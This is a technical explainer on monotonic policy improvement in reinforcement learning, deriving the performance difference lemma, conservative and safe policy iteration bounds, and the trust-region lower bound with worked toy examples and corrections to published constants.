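# Monotonic policy improvement under divergence penalties: when an update held close to the previous policy cannot lose value

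## Policies, values and two meanings of monotonic improvement

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. The program follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training changes the policy through a series of updates. Monotonic policy improvement means that no update lowers the policy's value. Some methods provably achieve this, under conditions that vary by method. Many of them keep each new policy close to the previous one, often by subtracting a penalty that grows with the divergence between the two, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ.

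Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an early guarantee of monotonic improvement for updates that blend a small share of a new policy into the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended it to any pair of policies, and methods derived from theirs are now commonly used to fine-tune language models. Both proofs start from the performance difference lemma, an identity that requires only a few definitions.

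### The definitions on a two-state example

The usual model of the setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

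In a simple example, a fruit-picking robot has two states, a near orchard and a far one. In the near orchard, it can pick, which earns a reward of 1 and keeps it there, or walk, which earns 0 and takes it to the far orchard. In the far orchard, it can pick, which earns 2, or idle, which earns 0. It never returns to the near orchard. Every run starts in the near orchard. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ.

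A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of action a in state s. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model is the policy. Suppose the robot's old policy π is to always pick in both orchards. The value function V_π(s) is the expected total of discounted rewards from state s onwards. Picking forever in the near orchard earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10, so V_π(near) = 10 and likewise V_π(far) = 20. The expected return J(π) is the average of V_π over the starting states, which is 10 here.

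Q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. Walking earns nothing now and a return of 20 from the next step on, so Q_π(near, walk) = 0.9 × 20 = 18. The advantage A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s.

| State | Action | Q_π | A_π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | pick | 10 | 0 |
| Near | walk | 18 | 8 |
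| Far | pick | 20 | 0 |
| Far | idle | 18 | −2 |

In every state, a policy's advantages average to zero under its own action probabilities. This follows from the definition of advantage, and several proofs use it.

The last definition is the visitation distribution, which records how often a policy reaches each state, with later visits counting less:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s under π).

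The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to 1. If each run stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, d_π(s) is the probability that it stops in state s. The old policy never leaves the near orchard, so d_π(near) = 1. For a policy that walks at the first step, the weights are 0.1 for the near orchard and 0.9 for the far one.

### The performance difference lemma

For any old policy π and new policy π',

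J(π') − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_π(s, a), with s drawn from d_π' and a from π'(·|s).

The gain is thus the *old* policy's advantage, averaged over the states that the *new* policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. In their textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford but add that it was implicit in the analysis of several earlier works.

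The proof follows a run of π' and keeps score with the old policy's values. Let s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … be the states and actions of the run. By the definition of Q, and on average over the next state,

A_π(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ V_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ).

Multiply both sides by γᵗ and add up the steps from 0 to m. Each of V_π(s₁), …, V_π(sₘ) now appears twice with the same power of γ, once with a plus sign from the step before and once with a minus sign from its own step. The pairs cancel, which is why the argument is called telescoping, and in expectation this leaves

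Σₜ γᵗ A_π(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V_π(s₀) + γᵐ⁺¹ V_π(sₘ₊₁).

Many versions of the proof skip the final term, but *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes it out. The term goes to zero as m grows because bounded rewards keep V_π bounded and γ is below 1, so the right-hand side becomes V_π'(s₀) − V_π(s₀). On the left-hand side, grouping the terms by state instead of by step turns the sum into 1/(1 − γ) times an average over d_π'. Averaging over starting states gives the lemma.

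We can check the lemma on a deliberately bad update, in which π' walks to the far orchard and then idles there forever, receiving no reward. The lemma gives a change in return of 10 × (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−2)) = −10, which matches the actual fall from 10 to 0.

Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the same result by recursion. The gap in value between the two policies at the first state equals the expected advantage of the first action plus γ times the expected gap at the next state, and the proof expands each later gap in the same way. Sun leaves as an exercise the undiscounted version for runs of fixed length H, where the gain is the sum of H expected advantages. That version suits a language model whose answers have at most H tokens.

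The cancellation does not require V_π to be a true value function. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) applies the same steps to an arbitrary function V. A policy's true value differs from the estimate V by the average of r + γV(next state) − V(current state) over the states that the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. An error in the estimate therefore matters in proportion to how often the policy encounters it.

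The original papers scale these quantities differently. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, which keeps them within the range of a single reward. Schulman and colleagues leave the factor 1 − γ out of the visitation distribution, so their form of the lemma has no 1/(1 − γ) in front.

### Exact policy iteration

The weights d_π'(s) in the lemma are unknown, but they are never negative. Suppose π' has a non-negative expected advantage in every state s, so that Σₐ π'(a|s) A_π(s, a) ≥ 0. Then the gain cannot be negative, whatever the weights are. The lemma also holds for runs that start in any single state, so V_π'(s) ≥ V_π(s) for every s.

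Such a π' always exists. The old policy's advantages average to zero in each state, so the best action has an advantage of zero or more, and choosing it in every state meets the condition. Policy iteration computes Q_π, switches to the action with the highest Q in each state, and repeats. In the first round, the robot switches to walking in the near orchard and keeps picking in the far one, which raises V(near) from 10 to 18 and leaves V(far) at 20. In the second round, picking in the near orchard has a Q of 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, less than the 18 for walking, so nothing changes and the policy is optimal.

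Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), explains why the procedure always stops. Each round strictly improves the policy until it is greedy with respect to its own values, and a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies (the robot has four). Agarwal and colleagues show that each round also multiplies the largest remaining error in Q by at most γ.

The guarantee requires exact values in every state and the freedom to set the action in one state without affecting any other. A neural network trained on samples provides neither. Schulman and colleagues point out that estimation and approximation errors will typically leave some states where the expected advantage of the new policy is negative. The weights on the states then affect whether the policy improves overall.

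### Improvement in every state and improvement on average

"Monotonic improvement" has two meanings. Policy iteration guarantees that the value does not fall in any state. The bounds of Kakade and Langford and of Schulman and colleagues guarantee only that J, the average value over starting states, does not fall. Improvement in every state implies improvement in J for any starting distribution, but J can improve while the value of some states falls.

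Suppose the robot's new policy walks to the far orchard and, once there, picks with probability 0.8 and idles with probability 0.2. The value of the far orchard drops from 20 to 16. The value of the near orchard rises from 10 to 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, and since every run starts there, J rises by 4.4. But a robot already in the far orchard would have done better under the old policy. If more than about 52% of runs started in the far orchard, the same update would lower J.

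Kakade and Langford ran into this conflict in their method, which improves the return from a fairly uniform distribution of starting states in order to learn about states that the policy rarely reaches. They concluded that, in general, not every update can also improve the return from the true starting distribution. The conflict lies in the intermediate steps, since an optimal policy is best from every state. But it can persist to the end when the policy has to come from a restricted class, such as the policies that a particular network can represent.

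For a language model, the starting states are prompts. Because J is an average over prompts, a guarantee that J will not decrease still allows worse answers to some of them. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution of prompts used to compute that average.

### Why the lemma is hard to use

If some states have a negative expected advantage, the sign of the change in J depends on how often π' visits them. Data collected by the old policy can provide the advantages but not the visit frequencies d_π', because nobody has run π' yet. These frequencies depend on π' in a complicated way, because changing the action in one state changes how often π' visits all the states downstream.

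The obvious substitute is d_π, the old policy's frequencies. Putting it into the lemma gives the surrogate objective, which is badly wrong in the robot's case. The old policy never visits the far orchard, so the surrogate includes only the advantage of 8 for walking. It therefore predicts a gain of 10 × 8 = 80 for any policy that walks, including the one that walks and then idles for ever. The best possible return is 18, and the true change for the idling policy is −10.

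The prediction is much more accurate for small steps. If the new policy walks with probability 0.01 in the near orchard, idles with probability 0.01 in the far one, and otherwise picks, the gain predicted from the old frequencies is 0.80 and the true gain is 0.72. Schulman and colleagues give the general reason: the surrogate matches J in both value and slope at the old policy, so a sufficiently small step that improves one improves the other. The slope alone doesn't determine how small the step must be. That requires a measure of how far the policy has moved.

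### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions p and q is half the sum of their absolute differences,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|,

or the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It bears directly on the unknown frequencies. *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) quotes a bound that Achiam and colleagues published in 2017: the TV between d_π and d_π' is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the TV between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 9. In the small step above, the robot moved 1% of its probability in the near orchard, so the bound allows 9% of the visits to shift. The actual figure is 8.3%, so the bound is not far off here.

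Algorithms more often penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions, taken under the first:

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The order of the policies matters in the KL divergence because KL(π‖π') averages over the old policy's actions and KL(π'‖π) over the new policy's. For example, if the old policy chooses between two actions in some state with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the new policy with 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(π‖π') = 0.511 and KL(π'‖π) = 0.368, while the TV is 0.4 in either order.

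Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2).

Because TV is symmetric, Pinsker's inequality holds for both orders of KL. In the example, where the true TV is 0.4, the two orders give upper bounds of 0.505 and 0.429. The inequality also holds for averages over states, since the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average. Constants differ between papers, partly because some define TV without the factor of one half, and Schulman and colleagues use the looser form TV² ≤ KL. Pinsker's inequality is of little use for large divergences, since at a KL of 2 the upper bound is already 1, which TV can never exceed. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares it with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which is tighter once KL exceeds about 1.594.

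A small KL therefore guarantees a small TV, which limits how much the distribution of visited states can shift. Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012), in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L_1 balls*, note that TV gives no upper bound on KL in general. If the old policy takes some action one time in a thousand and the new policy never takes it, the TV is only 0.001 and KL(π'‖π) is about 0.001, but KL(π‖π') is infinite.

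## Mixing a new policy with the old one

One way to take a small step is to move only part of the way to a candidate policy. If π' is the candidate, the mixture

π_α(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π'(a|s)

follows the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise, with a fresh draw at every step. It moves at most a share α of the probability in any state. Whether this is safe depends on the candidate's expected advantage in each state, Σₐ π'(a|s) A_π(s, a).

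### When every mixture is safe

Suppose the candidate's expected advantage is non-negative in every state. Then so is the mixture's:

Σₐ π_α(a|s) A_π(s, a) = (1 − α) × 0 + α × Σₐ π'(a|s) A_π(s, a) ≥ 0.

The zero is the old policy's expected advantage under itself. By the performance difference lemma, the value does not fall in any state, whatever α is. The argument applies to each state separately, so it still holds if α varies from state to state.

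The greedy policy used in policy iteration always meets the condition, so moving only part of the way to it is safe. For the fruit-picking robot, adopting the greedy policy in full raises the return from 10 to 18, and a mixture with α = 0.1 raises it from 10 to 14.2. In *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) found this fact about greedy policies in the proofs of several well-known results, but knew of no earlier explicit statement of it.

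### A better policy that is worse halfway

It is not enough for the candidate to have a higher return than the old policy. Suppose a run consists of two binary choices, with no discounting. The reward is 0 for the sequence 00, −1 for 01 or 10, and 10 for 11. The old policy always chooses 0 and the candidate always chooses 1, so a full jump gains 10. A mixture with weight q chooses 1 with probability q each time, and its return is

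2q(1 − q) × (−1) + q² × 10 = −2q + 12q².

At q = 0.1 this is −0.08, a loss. The mixture breaks even only at q = 1/6.

The candidate fails the condition at the first choice. Choosing 1 there has an advantage of −1, because the old policy would follow it with a 0. Choosing 1 a second time has a compensating advantage of 11, but in a state that the old policy never reaches. For small q, the mixture makes only one of the two changes much more often than it makes both.

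Exact policy iteration reaches the better policy without any loss. In the first round it changes only what happens after an initial 1, which doesn't affect the return yet. In the second round an initial 1 is worth 10, so the policy switches to it. Tossing a single coin before each run and following one policy throughout is also safe, and returns 10q, because the loss comes from switching between the policies within a run.

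Candidates of this kind can come from planning several steps ahead. In an example from Efroni and colleagues, a tightrope walker's old policy never approaches the rope and falls if placed on it. A planner that looks at least two steps ahead recommends walking across. Suppose falling costs c per step forever after and reaching the goal earns 1 per step. A mixture that gives the new policy weight α then lowers the value of the starting state whenever c > α/(1 − α). With c = 9, every mixture with α below 0.9 lowers it. Efroni and colleagues prove that when the planner looks two or more steps ahead, only α = 1, which adopts the new policy completely, is guaranteed not to lower value in any problem.

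### Averaging log-probabilities is different

The proof also depends on averaging the two policies' action probabilities. Neural-network policies usually output log-probabilities up to a constant, and averaging the outputs of two networks gives a different policy from the mixture. This policy can be worse than both of the original policies, even in a problem with a single state.

Suppose three actions have rewards 3, 0 and 3. The old policy is uniform, and the candidate policy chooses them with probabilities proportional to e³, e² and e⁻⁶.

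| Policy | Action 1 (reward 3) | Action 2 (reward 0) | Action 3 (reward 3) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| Candidate | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.0001 | 2.19 |
| Halfway, probabilities | 0.532 | 0.301 | 0.167 | 2.10 |
| Halfway, log-probabilities | 0.618 | 0.375 | 0.007 | 1.88 |

The candidate divides the probability of action 3 by about 3,700. Moving halfway to the candidate in log space still divides it by nearly 50, so action 3 is almost gone before action 1 has gained enough to make up for it. Some of the lost probability goes to action 2, which is worthless. A smaller step doesn't help here. Moving a tenth of the way in log space gives a return of 1.83. Log-space steps are safe for some candidates, notably those that reweight the old policy exponentially by Q.

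### Conservative policy iteration

Candidates based on estimated values rarely meet the condition in every state, so Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration requires a positive advantage only on average. Their policy advantage, written Ā here, is the average of A_π(s, a) when s is drawn from the old policy's visitation distribution d_π and a from the candidate. Runs of the old policy are enough to estimate it.

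For small α, the gain in return is about αĀ/(1 − γ), so a small enough mixture improves the policy whenever Ā is positive. In the example with two binary choices, the candidate's expected advantages along the old policy's run add up to −2, the slope of −2q + 12q² at q = 0. Conservative policy iteration would therefore reject the candidate, even though adopting it in full would raise the return by 10.

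To find out how small α has to be, Kakade and Langford count how often the mixture has already departed from the old policy. Before step t, it has used only the old policy's draws with probability (1 − α)ᵗ, and in that case the state has exactly the distribution it would have under the old policy. Otherwise the run could be anywhere. Let ε be the largest absolute value of the candidate's expected advantage in any state. Being in the wrong states can then cost at most 2ε, and the mixture follows the candidate only a share α of the time, so the expected shortfall at step t is at most 2αε(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ). Discounting and adding up the steps gives

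J(π_α) − J(π) ≥ αĀ/(1 − γ) − 2γεα² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))].

The penalty is quadratic because a loss requires two things: following the candidate now, and having followed it at least once before. Replacing the last factor in the denominator with the smaller 1 − γ gives a slightly weaker bound that is easier to maximise:

J(π_α) − J(π) ≥ αĀ/(1 − γ) − 2γεα²/(1 − γ)².

The best mixing weight is α = (1 − γ)Ā/(4γε), provided this is at most 1, and it guarantees a gain of Ā²/(8γε). Any weight up to twice as large is guaranteed not to lower the return.

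We can apply this to the robot's bad candidate from the previous section, the policy that walks, then idles forever and earns nothing. Here Ā and ε are both 8. The formula gives α = 0.028 and a guaranteed gain of 1.11, while the actual gain is 1.67. So mixing in a little of a very bad policy can improve the return. The bound is conservative. It guarantees improvement only for α below 0.056, but every α below 0.44 improves the return, and the best is about 0.14. Kakade and Langford state, without giving the example, that their original bound is exact for every α in some two-state problem. If so, a less conservative rule needs more information about the problem.

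Since ε is hard to estimate, the algorithm replaces it with an upper bound based on the largest possible reward R. In the scaling used here, the rule becomes α = (1 − γ)²Ā/(4R), with a guaranteed gain of (1 − γ)Ā²/(8R). For the robot, R = 2 and α = 0.01, the small step from the previous section. The guaranteed gain is 0.40, and the true gain is 0.72.

The full algorithm has a tolerance τ. In Kakade and Langford's scaling, where values lie between 0 and R, each round goes as follows:

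1. A learning procedure supplies a candidate whose policy advantage is within τ of the highest attainable.
2. Sampled runs give an estimate of that policy advantage, accurate to τ/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2τ/3, the algorithm stops.
4. Otherwise it subtracts τ/3 from the estimate, to be safe, multiplies the result by (1 − γ)/(4R) to get α, and mixes.

Every update then raises the return by at least τ²/(72R). The return cannot exceed R, so the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/τ² rounds, however many states there are. With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, that is 7,200 rounds. The estimates come from samples, so these guarantees hold only with high probability.

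When the algorithm stops, no candidate has a policy advantage of 2τ or more. The final policy may still be far from optimal, because policy advantage is an average over only the states that the final policy visits. The bound on the remaining gap grows with the largest ratio, across states, of an optimal policy's visits to the final policy's. Kakade and Langford limit this ratio by starting runs from a broad distribution of states.

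The guarantee for J seems to need less than Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) claim in *Reliable Critics*, where they object that methods of this type need accurate values for every state and action. A value estimate is good enough for step 1 if its error, taken at the worst action in each state, is small on average over the states that the old policy visits. Step 2 needs only a single average. Guarantees of improvement in every state need more than this.

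### Safe policy iteration

The bound above assumes the worst case, in which the candidate disagrees with the old policy completely and its expected advantage ranges from −ε to ε. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, derived a tighter bound that allows larger steps when the candidate is less extreme. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) tightened it again in a longer journal paper with the same title.

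Their 2021 bound uses two quantities. D is the TV between the candidate and the old policy, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. S is the span of the candidate's expected advantage, meaning its highest value in any state minus its lowest. The bound is

J(π_α) − J(π) ≥ αĀ/(1 − γ) − γDSα²/(1 − γ)².

The proof starts from the lemma and replaces the mixture's visitation distribution with the old policy's. The error from this swap is at most the TV between the two distributions times the span of the mixture's expected advantage. The span is enough because both distributions sum to 1, so adding a constant to the advantage in every state would not change the error. By the previous section's bound on visitation shift, the TV is at most γ/(1 − γ) × αD, and the span is αS. The penalty is the product of these two quantities, divided by the 1 − γ from the lemma.

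The best weight is now α = (1 − γ)Ā/(2γDS), with a guaranteed gain of Ā²/(4γDS). D is at most 1 and S is at most 2ε, and substituting these maximum values gives the earlier formulas. For the robot's bad candidate, D = 1 and S = 8 − (−2) = 10, so α rises from 0.028 to 0.044 and the guaranteed gain rises from 1.11 to 1.78.

If the formula gives an α above 1, the method adopts the candidate in full. This becomes more likely as the old policy approaches the candidate, because D and S both shrink. Metelli and colleagues prove that safe policy iteration reaches the optimum in finitely many rounds if values are exact, there is a single optimal policy and every state has a positive visit frequency. Conservative policy iteration always uses an α below 1 and only approaches the optimum. They also note that the greedy policy is no longer always the best candidate, since a less greedy one may have a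 smaller D.

Another version of safe policy iteration uses a separate weight α(s) for each state. This version leaves the policy unchanged in states where the candidate's expected advantage is negative. In the other states, it moves the policy toward the candidate as far as a common limit on the change in probabilities allows, and it chooses that limit by maximising a looser bound. The 2021 paper adds a version with a weight for each state and action, which shifts probability from the actions with the lowest Q to those with the highest. With two actions, these two versions are the same.

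The caution in these versions is unnecessary when the advantages are exact. If the weight is zero in every state with a negative expected advantage, the first result in this section applies, and even switching fully to the new policy in the remaining states is safe. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that a full step toward the true greedy policy is safe, and intend their methods for estimated values.

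### What the experiments found

Metelli and colleagues tested the methods on small problems. In the simplest, an agent moves left or right along a chain of states, and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. With 50 states, γ = 0.9 and exact values, ordinary policy iteration reached the optimal policy in one round. Safe policy iteration with a single weight took 44 rounds, and the versions with several weights took more than 100. Much of the single-weight version's advantage over the others came from its tighter bound. With the looser bound used by the others, it needed almost 300 rounds.

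The order changed when the methods had to estimate values from samples. These are the averages over ten runs on a four-state chain with γ = 0.5 and the strictest accuracy setting, where the best possible return is 1.80:

| Method | Rounds | Final return | Samples per round | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 262 | 1.59 | 1.9 million | about 507 million |
| Safe, single weight | 16.5 | 1.60 | 1.9 million | about 32 million |
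| Safe, weight per state | 15 | 1.80 | 13.3 million | about 199 million |

With a separate weight for each state, the method kept improving after the others had stopped, but it used about six times as many samples in total as it did with a single weight. Even the method that needed the fewest samples used about 32 million on a problem with four states and two actions.

In two further experiments, methods that mix policies converged where ordinary policy iteration cycled. In the first, a linear approximation of the values made ordinary policy iteration alternate between two poor policies, while both versions of safe policy iteration tested reached the optimum. In the second, a simplified blackjack game, the methods could choose only among three candidate policies. Ordinary policy iteration cycled among them, while the single-weight methods settled on a mixture of the three. The versions with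 several weights converged faster, to policies that no single-weight mixture can represent.

A fixed α also did well, although it came with no guarantee. On the chain with linear approximation, a constant α of 0.5, which the researchers chose after trying several values, reached the best return very quickly without oscillating. In a five-by-five grid world, a constant α of 0.05 also improved quickly, but it was a little unstable and ended slightly below the best of the safe methods. The sample sizes required by the theory were impractical in that grid, so the safe methods ran without their formal guarantee. For blackjack, the researchers lowered γ to 0.8 because the penalty was otherwise too conservative.

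In *Cautious Policy Programming*, Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021) argue that the constants in the bounds restrict the method to small problems. Calculating the 2013 step size requires the largest distance between the two policies in any state and the span of the expected advantage, and finding either means searching the whole state space. Substituting worst-case values avoids the search but makes the steps tiny.

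Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks. Each update adds another policy, so an exact mixture after 100 updates consists of 101 policies, all of which have to be stored. The alternative is to train a new network to imitate the mixture, which it will do imperfectly. Schulman and colleagues call mixture policies "unwieldy and restrictive in practice", so they extended the bound to policies that are not mixtures.

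## The lower bound for any two policies

A network trained by gradient steps has no mixing weight to measure how far it has moved, so Schulman and colleagues use the total variation (TV) distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities, which is defined for any two policies. Their lower bound on the new policy's return is the surrogate objective minus a penalty proportional to the square of the largest TV distance across all states.

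### The surrogate objective

Written out, the surrogate objective from the first section is

L_π(π') = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_π(s, a), with s drawn from d_π and a from π'(·|s).

We estimate it from runs of the old policy by multiplying the advantage of each sampled action by the probability ratio π'(a|s)/π(a|s), which corrects for the old policy having chosen the action. This works if the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

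The surrogate matches J in both value and slope at the old policy. Let g(s) = Σₐ π'(a|s) A_π(s, a) be the new policy's expected advantage in state s. When π' = π, g is zero in every state, so L_π(π) = J(π). The slopes match because J(π') − J(π) is the sum over states of d_π'(s) g(s), divided by 1 − γ. By the product rule, the derivative of each term is the change in d_π'(s) times g(s), plus d_π'(s) times the change in g(s). At the old policy g(s) is zero, so the first part vanishes, and the second parts give the slope of the surrogate. The shift in visit frequencies, which the surrogate ignores, therefore affects J only to second order.

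### Counting disagreements

Schulman and colleagues bound the second-order error by coupling the two policies, which means running them side by side with shared random numbers. If two distributions have a TV of α, we can draw a sample from each so that the two samples are equal with probability 1 − α. For example, suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the new policy with 0.9 and 0.1. They share a probability of 0.5 on the first action and 0.1 on the second, so we can make both take the same action with probability 0.6. Otherwise, the new policy takes the first action and the old policy takes the second.

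Both runs start in the same state, and as long as their actions agree, they can also share the random draw for the next state, so they visit the same states. Up to and including the first disagreement, the new policy acts in states that the old policy also reaches, and the surrogate evaluates its actions correctly. The surrogate can be wrong only if the actions disagree a second time, in a state that the old run may not have reached.

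Let α now be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and M the largest absolute advantage |A_π(s, a)| of any action in any state. The proof has three steps.

1. In every state, |g(s)| ≤ 2αM. The old policy's advantages average to zero, so g(s) equals the average of A_π(s, a') − A_π(s, a) over the coupled actions a' and a. The difference is zero when the actions agree and at most 2M when they don't, which happens with probability at most α.
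2. As in the proof for mixtures, the two runs are in the same state at step t with probability at least (1 − α)ᵗ. Otherwise their values of g can differ by at most 2 × 2αM, so the expected error at step t is at most 4αM(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ).
3. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up the steps gives a total error of at most 4γMα² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))]. Replacing the last factor with the smaller 1 − γ simplifies the expression.

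The result is the trust-region bound:

J(π') ≥ L_π(π') − 4γMα²/(1 − γ)².

Schulman and colleagues also prove the bound with matrices. They write the new policy's transition matrix as the old one plus a difference Δ and expand the return in powers of Δ. The terms with one Δ sum to the surrogate's predicted gain. The remainder contains Δ twice, and since each Δ is of order α, the error is again of order α², with the same constant.

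For the fruit-picking robot, M = 8 and γ = 0.9, so the penalty is 2,880α². The small step from the first section, with α = 0.01, has a predicted gain of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.29, so the guaranteed gain is 0.51. The true gain is 0.72. Because that step is also a mixture, the bound used in conservative policy iteration applies too. Its penalty is half as large, which raises the guaranteed gain to 0.66.

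With their looser form of Pinsker's inequality, Schulman and colleagues obtain a KL version:

J(π') ≥ L_π(π') − C × maxₛ KL(π(·|s)‖π'(·|s)), with C = 4γM/(1 − γ)².

The full inequality, which recent papers such as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) use, halves C. The bound also holds for KL(π'‖π).

### Why some papers print 2 instead of 4

The 4 is the product of two factors of 2. Two actions in the same state can differ in advantage by up to 2M, and the expected advantages of two states can differ by up to twice the largest one. Other definitions lead to other constants:

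| Penalty | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 4γMα²/(1 − γ)² | Any two policies. α is the largest TV, M the largest absolute advantage. |
| 2γGα²/(1 − γ)² | Any two policies. α is the largest TV, G the largest gap between the advantages of two actions in one state. |
| 2γε'α/(1 − γ)² | Any two policies. α is the largest TV, not squared, and ε' the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy in any state. |
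| 2γM/(1 − γ)² × largest KL | Any two policies, and either order of KL. |
| 2γεα²/(1 − γ)² | Mixtures only. α is the mixing weight, ε the candidate's largest absolute expected advantage. |

The 2015 conference version of Schulman and colleagues' paper used the constant for mixtures, 2ε, in its theorem for any two policies. In a mixture, ε refers to a separate candidate policy, whose expected advantage stays the same as α shrinks. Two arbitrary policies have no such candidate. If ε refers to the new policy instead, it shrinks with α, so the penalty falls like α³, too fast to cover the true error, which falls like α². A later revision corrected the constant to 4M. The conference version's algorithm, which combines the factor of 2 with M and a KL penalty, is still sound because Pinsker's inequality supplies a factor of ½.

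*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still pairs the 2 in the classical bound with the wrong definitions, namely the largest absolute advantage and the squared TV. A small example shows that the resulting penalty is too low. Suppose a run starts in a good state and can move to a bad one, which it never leaves. In the good state, action a earns −1 while b and c earn 1, and c leads to the bad state. In the bad state, a earns −1 and b earns 1. The old policy chooses a and b with equal probability in both states, so its value is zero everywhere, each advantage equals the reward, and M = 1. The new policy moves probability α from a to c in the good state, and from b to a in the bad state.

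With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the surrogate predicts a gain of 1.00, and the true gain is 0.38. The bound with a constant of 4 guarantees a gain of at least 0.10. A constant of 2 would raise that guarantee to 0.55, which is more than the true gain. The surrogate's error in this example exactly equals the expression in step 3 before the simplification, so no constant below 4 works for every α.

The slip does not affect Qi and colleagues' new results for language models, which rest on a separate proof. In that proof, each pair of steps contributes a factor of 4, and a text of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs, which gives the correct 2T(T − 1).

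### From a lower bound to guaranteed improvement

Let B_π(π') stand for the surrogate minus the penalty. It never exceeds J(π'), and at the old policy it equals J(π), because the penalty is zero there. Therefore

J(π') − J(π) ≥ B_π(π') − B_π(π).

If an update raises the lower bound B, it raises the true return J by at least as much. The new policy then replaces the old one, which gives a new B that equals J at the new policy, and the procedure repeats. This is a minorise-maximise algorithm, as is the expectation-maximisation method in statistics.

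Any increase in B is enough, so the update does not have to find the maximum. It can also search a limited set of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent. The old policy is always in that set and scores J(π), so the best candidate scores at least J(π). *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the same argument with a TV penalty and notes that TV arises naturally from the proof.

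The lower bound B equals the return J at the old policy, so an update that does not lower B cannot lower J. Whether B allows any improvement also depends on its slope there. The squared TV penalty has zero slope at the old policy, so B and J have the same slope at that point. If a small change to the policy's parameters would raise J at a positive rate, it would therefore raise B too. A penalty with a positive slope at the old policy can also guarantee that the return does not fall, but it may do so by ruling out every update.

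The argument assumes exact advantages. It also requires α to cover every state, including those that the old policy never reaches.

### A task with two choices

Consider the two binary choices from the previous section with the signs of the rewards reversed. The reward is 0 for the sequence 00, 1 for 01 or 10, and −10 for 11, with no discounting. A single parameter q is the probability of choosing 1 both times, and the old policy has q = 0. The true return is

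J = 2q(1 − q) − 10q² = 2q − 12q².

Under the old policy, choosing 1 has an advantage of 1 at the first step and at the second step after a 0. At the second step after a 1, its advantage is −11, because it gives a reward of −10 where the old policy would have earned 1. The old policy never reaches that state, so the surrogate excludes it and equals 2q.

For the lower bound, we can keep the new policy's actual expected advantages instead of replacing them with 2αM. They are q after a 0 and −11q after a 1, so the largest absolute value is 11q. The states differ only at the second step, where the TV between their distributions is q. The error is thus at most 2 × q × 11q, and the lower bound is 2q − 22q². The theorem's own constant, 4M with M = 11, gives the weaker bound 2q − 44q². (The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is a discounted count of pairs of steps, and here there is only one pair.)

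| Objective to maximise | Best q | True return at that q |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 2q | 1 | −10 |
| True return, 2q − 12q² | 1/12 | 0.083 |
| Lower bound, 2q − 22q² | 1/22 | 0.066 |
| Lower bound with 4M, 2q − 44q² | 1/44 | 0.039 |

Maximising the surrogate leads to the worst possible result, even though the surrogate has the correct slope at q = 0. Any q above 1/6 lowers the return. Maximising the lower bound gives a step about half as long as the best one and achieves 79% of the available gain.

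Each further update moves q 6/11 of the way from its current value to 1/12. The second update gives q = 0.066 and a return of 0.080, and the third gives a return of 0.083. The sequence converges to the best shared q. A policy that could choose 1 first and 0 second would earn 1, but it is outside the policy class, so monotonic improvement within the class cannot reach it.

The task also shows that the mismatched constant in the conference version can make a harmful update look safe. If ε is the new policy's largest expected advantage, 11q, the formula 2εα² gives a penalty of 22q³. Maximising 2q − 22q³ gives q = 0.17, but the true return there is about −0.015, which is worse than the old policy's return.

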